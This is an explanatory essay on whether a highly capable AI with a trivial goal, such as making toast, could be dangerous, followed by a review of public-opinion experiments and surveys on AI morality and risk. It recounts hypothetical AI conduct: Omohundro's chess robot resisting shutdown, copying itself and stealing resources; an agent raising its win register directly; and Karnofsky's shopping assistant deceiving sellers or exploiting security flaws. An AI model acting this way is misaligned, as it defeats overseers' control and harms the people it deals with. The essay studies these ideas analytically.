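# Could an intelligent machine with a trivial goal be dangerous? Public intuitions, arguments and evidence

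## What the toaster question asks

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that artificial intelligence will not turn on humanity, because it has no goals of its own. He wrote that AI is a machine and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will." An ordinary toaster does one job and then stops. The toaster question is whether a toaster that could plan as well as any person, but still pursued nothing except toast, would be dangerous.

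Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have argued over versions of this question for at least twenty-five years, usually with chess or paperclips in place of toast. The answer depends on whether a modest goal guarantees modest behaviour however capable the machine is, or whether a capable machine could change much of the world to reach a goal as modest as making toast.

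### What "it only makes toast" can mean

The phrase can mean four things. It may describe a narrow system, one that can do only one kind of thing, such as a kitchen toaster or Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), did not count Deep Blue as a superintelligence because it was smart only at chess. The phrase may instead describe a trivial goal, meaning one with mundane content, whatever the abilities of the system that has it. It may suggest a bounded goal, which a system can fully meet, such as making one slice of toast by eight o'clock. Or it may suggest an open-ended goal, for which more is always better, such as making as much toast as possible.

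Narrowness concerns what a system can do, triviality concerns what its goal is about, and boundedness concerns whether that goal can ever be completed. Knowing one of these is not enough to determine either of the others.

| | One slice by eight o'clock (bounded) | As much toast as possible (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | A kitchen toaster with a timer | A factory toasting line that runs for as long as bread comes down the belt |
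| System that plans as well as a person | A household robot that checks the bread bin the night before and goes out for a loaf if it is empty | A robot that ranks every plan by the number of slices it yields, with no number at which it stops |

The goal is trivial in all four cells. The toasting line has an open-ended job, but it can't do anything about a shortage of bread. The dispute is about the robots, which can.

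Capability, or intelligence, here means how well a system achieves goals across many situations, whatever the goals are. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of intelligence, which often includes wisdom and good sense. Bostrom uses the word in much the same way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. For the household robot, making toast is the final goal, while getting bread and finding a working socket are instrumental goals. Bostrom's paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

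### Where the thought experiments come from

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, usually gets the credit for the oldest of these stories, though the attribution is shaky. A machine is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It converts the matter of the solar system into computers to search for a proof, killing humanity in the process. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits Minsky only "possibly", and cites a longer discussion in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

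Better testimony supports a chess version. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalled a conversation with him from about 1990. Minsky remarked that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine that tries to play perfect chess.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026 without the destruction of the solar system. This shows that the task alone does not make the catastrophe inevitable, but it is limited evidence against the story, which is about a machine with vast power and no other concern.

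Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in 2003 to illustrate a "completely arbitrary" sole goal that a superintelligence might have. He deliberately chose a dull one. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that making paperclips has little apparent danger or emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so any harm that follows can't be blamed on the content of the goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro then gave the argument a general form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he disputed the idea that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless," using a chess robot as his example. In a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that without very careful design such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Being turned off, for example, would stop it from playing chess. In *The Basic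 AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while members of some lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout him down.

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the chess robot a score that rewards winning "as many games of chess as possible". That goal is open-ended, so a robot built to win a single game and then stop would be a different case.

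Bostrom's 2012 paper gives three examples in one sentence: a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines; one that calculates the digits of pi indefinitely; and one that maximises the number of paperclips in all the space and time it could reach. These goals differ in whether they can be completed, though writers tend to cite them as interchangeable. The digits of pi never run out, and there could always be another paperclip, but the sand on Boracay is finite, so a count of it can end. Minsky's mathematician could also finish its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An objection that deals only with "as many as possible" therefore does not address the sand counter or Minsky's mathematician.

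### Four reasons to find this absurd

Many people who hear these stories think there is a mistake in them, and they often give one of four reasons.

- A machine wants nothing. It is an object, and talk of its goals is a figure of speech.
- A small goal has small effects. Whatever a machine does for the sake of toast will be on the scale of toast.
- A clever machine would understand what we meant. Nobody who asks for toast is asking for the planet to become a bakery, and a machine able to plan like a person would know it.
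- A clever machine would see that the goal is pointless, or would behave well. Intelligence brings better aims with it, or at least some decency.

These beliefs do not all fit together. Someone who thinks machines want nothing cannot easily also believe that a clever one would come to want something better than toast. Only the last two beliefs depend on the machine being clever. The belief that the effects would be small is about the goal, and would apply equally to a dim machine. Answering one belief therefore does not answer the others. The belief that a machine wants nothing has to be addressed first, because if it is right there is nothing left to discuss.

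### Whether a machine can have a goal

Andreessen supports that belief by arguing that animals have motives because billions of years of evolution primed them for a struggle to survive. AI has no such past, he says, because it is mathematics and code, which people build, own and control. He concludes that it is a category error to think AI has a motive for killing anyone.

Andreessen's opponents agree that machines lack evolved drives, but disagree with him about what follows. Andreessen infers that machines have no goals at all, while Bostrom infers that they could have any goal. Bostrom opens by warning against reading human motives into machines, and one of his examples, similar to the toaster, is a vending machine that "is taking a long time to think about my hot chocolate". He writes that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, reputation or its own survival. Omohundro's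 chess robot does not fear death either, and its plan includes staying switched on only because that helps it win games.

The argument that a machine has no goals assumes that a goal must be something felt, but the word also has a plainer use. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, prefers the verb "aim" and explains it with the chess program Deep Blue. The program calculates where each possible move might lead and how it would fit into a longer sequence. The more likely a sequence is to end in checkmate for its side, the more likely the program is to play the moves in it. In that sense Deep Blue aims at checkmate, whether or not it wants or feels anything or is alive. Omohundro similarly defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers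 or anything else.

On this account, a goal is a description of how a system selects actions, and the description can be good or bad. It is a poor description of a kitchen toaster, which will heat a beer mat if someone puts one in the slot and does nothing if unplugged. "It wants to make toast" predicts nothing more than "the wire heats until the timer trips". But if a robot finds the socket dead, tries another, and then borrows a neighbour's grill, "it is trying to make toast" is the shortest accurate summary of its behaviour and the best guide to its next move. This leaves open whether the robot has any inner experience.

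Andreessen uses this plainer way of talking in his own essay, where he promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". The critic Alan Jacobs, in his annotated copy of the essay, calls the shift between virtuous tutor and mere code a bait and switch. On a kinder reading, "patient" describes how the tutor acts and implies no feelings. But then "has a goal" can also describe how a system acts, and the toaster comparison no longer rules anything out.

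### Whether real systems fit the description

A better objection accepts the plain sense of "goal" but doubts that it fits the AI systems people actually build. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research blog, replies to Omohundro that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space of options it searches. Deep Blue, for example, compares chess positions, none of which contains an off switch, so no amount of extra searching would lead it to protect one.

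This is right about Deep Blue, and it corrects the loose claim that any chess program is potentially dangerous. It is less reassuring for systems with more options. Karnofsky asks his readers to imagine an assistant with a web browser and limited access to a bank account, whose user types "Please buy me a great TV for a great price." The assistant could send emails, make phone calls, and write and run code. It could also deceive a seller or exploit a security flaw without any malice. Karnofsky claims only that such moves are available, not that they are likely. He expects companies to notice and stop the flagrant cases, but he worries about the ones they miss.

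Drexler doubts that a highly capable system has to be an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals through its own actions in the world. His 2015 report contrasts two paths. On one, a system picks up broad knowledge of the world, develops long-range goals and acts on plans of global scope. On the other, specialised systems work on problems people give them, use the computing resources people assign, and finish by delivering an answer. His examples include superintelligent theorem provers, which would do the work of Minsky's machine without seeking to take over planets. He later developed the idea into a full alternative picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, which he presented in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) brought it to a wider readership. Drexler does not regard this path as automatically safe, noting that people could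 assemble risky systems out of safe components.

Omohundro argues that capable systems will drift towards having clear goals anyway. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by its own preferences, and a rival could charge it for every leg. A system whose choices never waste resources in this way must behave as if it were maximising a single score, a result economists call the expected utility theorem. Omohundro argues that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will therefore remove its own inconsistencies until it behaves like that. The argument is weakest where it moves from the theorem to real machines, because the theorem describes a perfectly consistent agent and does not show that any particular system is close to being one. Omohundro observes that markets and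 evolution remove only the inconsistencies that competitors are already exploiting. The argument therefore assumes that future machines will revise themselves thoroughly enough to remove the rest.

Even when a system seems to have a goal, it can be hard to tell what the goal is. The shopping assistant may be trying to find a good television or, as Karnofsky concedes, to get a high satisfaction score from its user, and in ordinary use the two look the same. Omohundro's chess robot is similarly ambiguous because a register inside it counts the games it has won. If its goal is to win games, it plays chess, but if its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can raise the number directly. Systems that learn by trial and error have no written goal to consult. They might have one stable goal or a set of habits that vary with the situation.

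Current systems may therefore not resemble the perfect, single-minded maximiser of the old stories. But the worry about toast only requires a system that, during a single task, chooses actions by their results and finds ways around obstacles. Experiments are needed to show whether real systems do this, and how far they go.

### Why it matters in 2026

Karnofsky's shopping assistant was hypothetical when he described it. Companies now sell general-purpose agents that browse the web, run code and make purchases, and people give them trivial errands every day. In a May 2026 Fortune headline, Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, called this the year that agents go mainstream. Amon has a commercial interest in that claim, but the industry is clearly moving toward general-purpose agents rather than the answer-delivering specialists that Drexler hoped for.

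People also don't usually say whether an errand has an end. The request for a great TV at a great price is less bounded than it looks, because the price could always be a little lower, even though one television is enough.

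## Experiments on whether people expect smarter machines to be better behaved

One of the four common reactions to the toaster question is that a clever machine would behave well because intelligence brings some decency with it. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments, with 3,895 participants in the United Kingdom, that tested whether people believe this. On average, participants expected a more intelligent AI to know more about right and wrong than a less intelligent one, and to care more about others. They were much less sure that it would be safe.

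### OmegaAI and Tom

In most of the studies, participants read a short description of an imaginary agent, then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). In the five main studies, the agent was either an AI named OmegaAI or a man named Tom. The comparison with Tom tests whether people also expect smarter humans to be better behaved, in which case the belief is not specifically about machines.

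Studies 1a and 2a compared high intelligence with low. In Study 1a, some participants read that experts had tested the agent and rated its intelligence as extremely high, and the rest read that the experts had rated it as very low. Myers and Everett asked everyone to suppose that the experts were right.

In Studies 1b and 2b, participants instead rated an agent of very low intelligence, read about a breakthrough that made its intelligence superhuman, and then rated it again. Tom took a pill, while OmegaAI was improved by an advance in machine learning. This design isolates the effect people expect intelligence to have, because the story changes nothing else about the agent. However, participants may guess what the researchers are looking for, and they may feel that their second answer should differ from their first. The high-against-low design largely avoids that problem, so it matters that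 both designs gave the same main result.

Four pilot studies came first, all about AI alone. In Pilot A, participants read either that experts expect AI to overtake humans soon or that experts think it won't come close. In Pilot B, OmegaAI either identified a promising vaccine or produced nonsense about one. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the vaccine story mixes up being intelligent with doing good, so they described intelligence in general terms from then on. Pilots C and D introduced the sudden breakthrough, first for a chatbot about as good as ChatGPT and then for a rudimentary autonomous agent.

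Myers and Everett describe all nine studies as pre-registered, meaning that they filed their plans before collecting the data. However, their supplement lists Study 1a as an exception while also linking to its registration.

### Higher intelligence, higher moral ratings

In Study 1a, participants rated the morality of the unintelligent OmegaAI at 2.55 on average and that of the highly intelligent one at 3.49. For Tom, the averages were 4.25 and 4.85. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual answers, was 0.76 for OmegaAI and 0.64 for Tom, both fairly large by the standards of psychology. A d of 0.76 means that if you picked one person at random from each OmegaAI group, the one who had read about the intelligent version would give the higher rating about seven times in ten.

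The sudden breakthrough in Study 1b raised OmegaAI's morality rating from 2.43 to 3.54 (d = 0.78) but Tom's only from 3.99 to 4.22 (d = 0.17). In these before-and-after studies, d is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so it is not strictly comparable with d in Study 1a.

These results suggest that people think intelligence makes a machine less bad, but not good. A rating of 3.49 is below the middle of the scale. When Myers and Everett asked participants in Studies 1a and 1b for a comparison with the average person, they rated even the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral. Participants in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) also doubted that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, rating the likelihood at 2.62, where 3 meant "somewhat".

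A simple explanation would be the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence our judgement of all the others. Consistent with this, participants who read that an agent was highly moral, or had suddenly become so, also thought it more intelligent. The increase was larger for Tom in Study 1a and for OmegaAI in Study 1b. Myers and Everett argue that the halo effect cannot be the whole explanation, because it should raise every rating about equally. In their data, intelligence raised some moral ratings far more than others and often left ratings of danger unchanged.

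Research on warmth and competence also suggests that people do not automatically expect a more competent machine to be better behaved. Psychologists use warmth (being friendly, trustworthy and caring) and competence (being capable and intelligent) to describe how people judge one another, and *From tools to thieves* (2025) applies both dimensions to AI. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), researchers varied how competent the generated faces of AI managers looked. Ratings of warmth differed reliably only for the male faces. This does not contradict Myers and Everett, because a face is a much weaker cue than a statement that experts have found an AI to be brilliant. It does suggest that the effect depends on how people learn about the AI's competence.

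We also can't tell from a higher moral rating whose morality people have in mind. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four earlier studies with 2,604 participants. It found that people expect AI advisers to lean towards judging acts by their overall consequences, and that they distrust advisers who do so.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

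"Moral" can describe what an agent understands or what it cares about. Myers and Everett call the first moral competence and the second moral motivation. In their example, someone may know that kicking a dog will hurt it, that the dog doesn't want to be kicked and that most people would condemn it, and still not mind doing it. A capable toast-making robot with only moral competence would know that taking a neighbour's bread is theft and could predict the neighbour's reaction. Based on that knowledge, it might leave the bread alone or take it while the neighbour is out.

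According to the orthogonality thesis, a more intelligent machine could understand morality better without caring about it more. Moral norms are facts about how people think and behave, and a system that is good at learning about the world can learn them. Some philosophers hold, however, that truly understanding a moral reason is enough to make a rational agent act on it.

In Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett therefore asked about competence and motivation separately. Three questions on competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting which actions would turn out well or badly, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Three questions on motivation covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Participants were also told to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, so that a highly intelligent AI is one that "can more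 competently, creatively and effectively achieve its goals", whether or not those goals are good.

Ratings of moral motivation rose anyway. In Study 2a, OmegaAI's average rating for moral competence was 2.08 in the low version and 4.01 in the high version (d = 1.55), while its average for moral motivation rose from 2.77 to 4.03 (d = 0.89). In Study 2b, the breakthrough raised OmegaAI's average rating for moral motivation from 2.76 to 4.51 (d = 1.07) and Tom's from 3.94 to 4.78 (d = 0.56). Becoming better at achieving whatever goals it had therefore raised the machine's rating by about 1.75 points on a seven-point scale, roughly twice the man's gain.

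Myers and Everett find it remarkable that people link intelligence and morality more strongly for AI than for humans, since there are better reasons to expect the link in humans, who depend on cooperation. But the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the link itself. The difference appears in the before-and-after ratings of Studies 1b and 2b, where OmegaAI started well below Tom and so had more room to rise. In Study 1a, intelligence raised the perceived morality of both by statistically similar amounts, as it did their perceived moral motivation in Study 2a.

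In Study 3, participants read about the same kind of breakthrough and then rated directly how it had affected the agent, using a slider from −50 ("drastically reduced") through 0 ("remain the same") to 50 ("drastically increased"). OmegaAI's average ratings were 19 for moral competence and 14 for moral motivation, and Tom's were 19 and 12. The average increase in OmegaAI's motivation was nearly as large as the spread between participants (d = 0.92). On average, then, participants said that becoming more intelligent would make an agent care more about acting morally, but they expected the moral gain to be much smaller than the gain in intelligence itself, which averaged 43.

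What participants meant by "motivation" is less clear. On one item, they rated how fair and impartial the agent would be, and a machine might score well because it has no friends to favour. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people who considered AI for checking that others follow moral rules often mentioned its lack of ulterior motives. This is closer to believing that a machine wants nothing than to believing that it wants good things.

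People could also have given an unintelligent AI low ratings because it seems too simple to have motives, rather than because it seems callous. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which collected ratings of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, found that entities with more perceived mental agency also got higher ratings for moral agency. OmegaAI's rating may therefore have risen from 2.76 to 4.51 partly because people thought it had become capable of caring, as well as because they thought it did care.

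### More trust, but not less danger

People mostly didn't rate smarter machines as safer, which they should have done if they thought that smarter machines were simply better. The table shows the average ratings of AI in each study, with the less intelligent version first. The morality column gives ratings of moral motivation for Studies 2a, 2b and 3, which measured it separately.

| Study | Morality | Trustworthiness | Danger |
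|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b | 2.76 → 4.51 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |
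| Study 3 (slider, −50 to 50) | +14 | +18 | +13 |

Perceived danger rose clearly in Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3. It did not reliably change in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a. It fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b, but in both cases the data fit "no change" about as well as they fit a real drop. Trust rose in every study except Pilot C, where it fell slightly. Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence increased trust across all their studies, which overlooks Pilot C.

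Whether people say that an AI becomes more dangerous as it gets smarter seems to depend heavily on how they are asked. Studies 2b and 3 used much the same story, in which a breakthrough makes a very unintelligent AI superhuman. Participants in Study 2b rated the AI's danger before and after the breakthrough, and their ratings fell slightly. Participants in Study 3 were asked directly how the breakthrough had changed the danger, and they said it had risen, by 13 points on average (d = 0.46). They also said the AI had become more trustworthy (d = 0.78).

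The AI's starting level of intelligence may also matter. In Pilots C and D, the AI began at roughly the level of existing chatbots, and participants rated its danger at about 4. In Studies 1a to 2b, the weaker AI was very unintelligent, and participants rated its danger between 4.4 and 4.7. Perhaps people worry about incompetent machines as well as powerful ones, so extra intelligence removes one danger and adds another. This is only a guess, because the ratings come from separate groups of participants and Myers and Everett did not test the explanation.

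People reacted differently to Tom, the human. In Study 2b, suddenly becoming brilliant made him seem more dangerous (3.33 to 3.87) but not reliably more trustworthy. Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence made the human seem less dangerous in Study 1a, but the averages in their supplement show a small rise in perceived danger, from 3.18 to 3.40, which is not statistically significant.

The researchers explain the mixed results on AI by suggesting that people see intelligence as a sign of better motives, even though it also makes an agent more able to do harm. Study 3 offers some evidence for this. Participants who expected a larger gain in moral motivation tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger, while expecting a gain in moral competence did not predict less danger. Among people who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in competence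 trusted the agent slightly less. They seem to have understood that an agent which knows more about morality without caring more about it is not reassuring. However, these findings are correlations between people's answers, and the link between motivation and danger was weak.

Participants gave priority to motives, which fits earlier research. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarises that research as showing that perceived warmth affects trust in AI more than perceived competence does.

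### Whether this is an illusion

Myers and Everett call the belief a "moral illusion" of intelligence, but participants were arguably not mistaken. Their answers were best guesses about an AI they knew little about. As Myers and Everett acknowledge, the orthogonality thesis says that a machine can be intelligent without having good goals, not that intelligence and good goals are unrelated in the machines people actually build. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect the more intelligent of two commercial AI systems to behave better.

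*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models made moral judgements closer to people's. Takemoto gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, then compared each model's priorities with those of people who had answered similar dilemmas in a worldwide online experiment. A model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer to the human answers, and size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

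Myers and Everett cite this result but attribute it largely to safety training. Developers reward models for answers that people approve of, train them on written principles, and pay testers to look for bad behaviour. Myers and Everett argue that a highly capable model would not show the same alignment without that work. If they are right, the public's inference is roughly correct about today's products but for the wrong reason, and it would fail if a company cut its safety work or released a powerful model without any.

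Takemoto's data cannot show whether they are right. He mostly chose models that developers had tuned for conversation, because untuned models often give unreliable answers to conversational prompts. A good test would compare large and small models with and without safety training. Takemoto did find that release date added nothing once he had accounted for size, but this is weak evidence against better training as the explanation, because release date is a poor measure of safety training and 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

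His study also measured judgements, which are part of moral competence. Giving the usual human answer about a runaway car shows that a model can identify that answer, but not what it would do if the answer got in the way of its own task. The usual human answer is also not always right, since the dilemmas tested whether people favour the fit over the fat and those of high social status over those of low.

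Myers and Everett say that training makes a system behave as if it cares, without giving it real concern for human welfare. This is persuasive if caring has to be felt. But "goal" also has a plainer sense, which describes how a system selects its actions. In that sense, a machine that reliably avoided harm in new situations, even when this hindered its task, would have a kind of moral motivation. It would then be useful to know whether a machine's good behaviour would hold up under those conditions, which can't be learned from people's ratings of an imaginary AI.

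"Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the general expectation that better AI systems will behave better. It fits Studies 2b and 3 more closely, because the only stated change was that the agent had become better at achieving its goals, whatever they were. That by itself gives no reason to expect kinder goals. However, the studies did not record why people expected what they did, and participants may have assumed that responsible developers had built OmegaAI to be helpful. Myers and Everett doubt this, because the story attributed the change only to a breakthrough in intelligence and because people drew the same inference about Tom, who has no developers.

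They also worry that people who think smarter AI is automatically safer might stop demanding the safety work that makes it safe. Their results give some reason to doubt this. Participants trusted the smarter AI more, but in most of the studies they saw it as at least as dangerous as before.

### The missing trivial goal

All nine samples were UK residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The pilots and Studies 1a and 1b measured morality with one main question, and trust and danger had only one question each throughout. The agents were imaginary, so participants risked nothing by trusting them. The results were published in 2026, but Everett (2026) says in the archive entry for the data, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, that the team collected the answers in 2023, before most people had seen an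 AI agent run errands on its own.

Myers and Everett never told participants what OmegaAI was trying to do, which is the largest gap in their work on the question of trivial goals. Participants had to supply a goal themselves, and many may have pictured a helpful chatbot. No condition gave the AI a trivial goal such as making toast, and no published experiment appears to have directly tested how people judge a highly capable machine with one.

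Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to this question, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They told 254 American adults about Corion, an artificial assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In one version, Corion could not turn itself on. In the other, it switched itself on when a cool breeze blew through the room, dropped its calculations, and decided to pursue a harmless-sounding goal instead, reading about wind and heat. People who read about the independent Corion rated AI in general as slightly more harmful (d = 0.28), although they were no more likely to support bans on advanced AI. The experiment cannot show whether the harmless-sounding goal reassured anyone, because it varied Corion's independence rather than its goal, and participants rated the harm from AI in general rather than from Corion.

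Myers and Everett suspect that mundane goals make danger harder to notice, because people look for bad intentions and find none in a mundane goal. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that OmegaAI's only goal is to make toast and others that its goal is to cure diseases, and varying its intelligence in both groups. If participants rated the toast-making machine's danger as low however intelligent it was, people would be judging the machine by its goal. If their ratings rose with its intelligence, the public would already share some of Omohundro's worry about the chess robot. The experiment could also compare the goal of making one slice of toast with that of making as much toast as possible, to see whether people notice the difference.

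## What surveys and classroom discussions show about public views

Ratings like those Myers and Everett collected measure how dangerous people think a machine is, but not how they imagine it doing harm. Surveys in which people explain their reasons in their own words are better evidence of that. Most of the harm people describe comes from human wrongdoing, machines that work badly, or relying on machines too much. The published answers almost never mention a machine that does harm by being very good at a harmless job.

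### Reasons for worrying

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and 57 per cent rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* sorts the main reasons this group gave. The most common, at 27 per cent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18 per cent mentioned misinformation, 17 per cent doubted that people could control AI, and 11 per cent feared crime and other deliberate misuse.

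People's most common worry does involve harm without malice. Schoolchildren, for example, could stop learning to think for themselves without anyone wishing them ill. But the machine in that example isn't pursuing a goal. Only the worry about control, which about one in ten of all the adults surveyed gave as their main reason, could cover a toast-making robot that works around obstacles. Even that theme is broader than it sounds, since the man Pew quotes to illustrate it was complaining that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

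### Reasons for not worrying

Pew could not analyse why some respondents saw little risk, because there were too few of them, but an older study did examine sceptics' reasons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Its follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, surveyed another 1,101 US adults and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by reason. An explanation could be counted under more than one reason.

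| Reason for disagreeing (2023) | Share of the 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed." |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
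| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | AI could not cause extinction "without a physical body" |

The reasons closest to people's reactions to the toaster question were that AI will stay under control, which only about 30 people gave, and that it is not capable of harm, which 17 gave. More people may have held these beliefs, because the researchers counted only what people wrote. The statement's comparison with nuclear war also probably drew attention away from these beliefs by giving people something easier to dispute. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the US population, and warns that people may invent reasons after the fact.

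Several of the sceptics assumed that an AI would need a motive for killing people, though Minsky's imaginary machine kills everyone without having one. One sceptic thought a takeover unlikely because AIs "don't experience actual emotion", and another could not see why AI "would want us to be extinct".

Nobody argued in the published replies that an AI would be safe because its goal is trivial. One person came closest by saying that AI is currently "just taking information and rewriting it", but that remark is about AI's narrow abilities, and the same person thought things might be different in a few years.

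### What polls of worry leave open

Those explanations date from 2023, and polls in 2026 show widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

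The level of concern that polls record depends heavily on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

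The difference between the 2023 and 2026 figures therefore doesn't show how much worry has risen. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which tracks this concern over time, is a better guide. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

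These figures don't show how people think the disaster would happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, divide scenarios in which AI kills nearly everyone into five groups. In four of them, a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing, and in the fifth nobody does. A person who pictures a terrorist using AI to design a virus and one who pictures Minsky's machine could both tell a pollster that they are very concerned.

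Quinnipiac asked respondents whether they worried more about people using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Fifty-two per cent said people and 33 per cent said AI agents. The question separates human misuse from harm by machines, but the 33 per cent could include people who fear a hostile machine as well as people who fear an indifferent one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could also describe either fear.

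*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9 per cent of Americans surveyed in 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. At least 5 per cent must have agreed with both, which seems contradictory. They may have answered carelessly, but the two beliefs are compatible if people use AI they control to cause extinction.

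Pollsters have a practical reason for not asking about mechanisms. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that surveys of the general public stick to high-level attitudes. Pew would avoid even a term like "algorithmic bias", and around a fifth of people still answer "not sure" to some questions about AI.

### One instructor's students

Classroom discussions allow follow-up questions. In 2026 an instructor who teaches global politics at a US public university published an account of how students there think about AI. Every student submitted written views before class, and those who wanted to speak joined a discussion. The instructor also drew on a day-long workshop for a student organisation. Few students in the courses had a technical background, but they had read about AI risk, heard lectures on it, and nearly finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's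 programming agent.

The students broadly agreed that AI will not go rogue, because it has no desires. In their view, it does nothing until someone types a prompt, and then it follows the prompt. The instructor suggested that an AI might at least act as if it had goals, but the students rejected that too. They thought an AI agent might fail at a task, even disastrously, but would stop when told to.

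They found the paperclip story interesting but thought it contained a mistake. In their view, a highly capable system would have the common sense to understand that a request for paperclips is not a request to extract the iron from people's blood. They assumed that a system that understood the request would also do what the user meant.

Replying to readers, the instructor suggested that many students hold "a kind of intuitive moral realism". On this view, objective standards of right and wrong exist, and a sufficiently intelligent AI would know and follow them. This explanation resembles what Myers and Everett found, but it doesn't fit well with some of the students' other answers. The students agreed that someone could give a highly capable AI the task of killing everyone, and they compared that danger to nuclear weapons. An AI that followed objective moral standards would refuse the task.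 Their answers make more sense if they expected AI to understand its user's intentions and carry them out, good or bad.

The instructor never asked students whether someone could deliberately build an AI to harvest blood for paperclips, though that question would best distinguish between these explanations. The instructor suspects that at least some students would say no.

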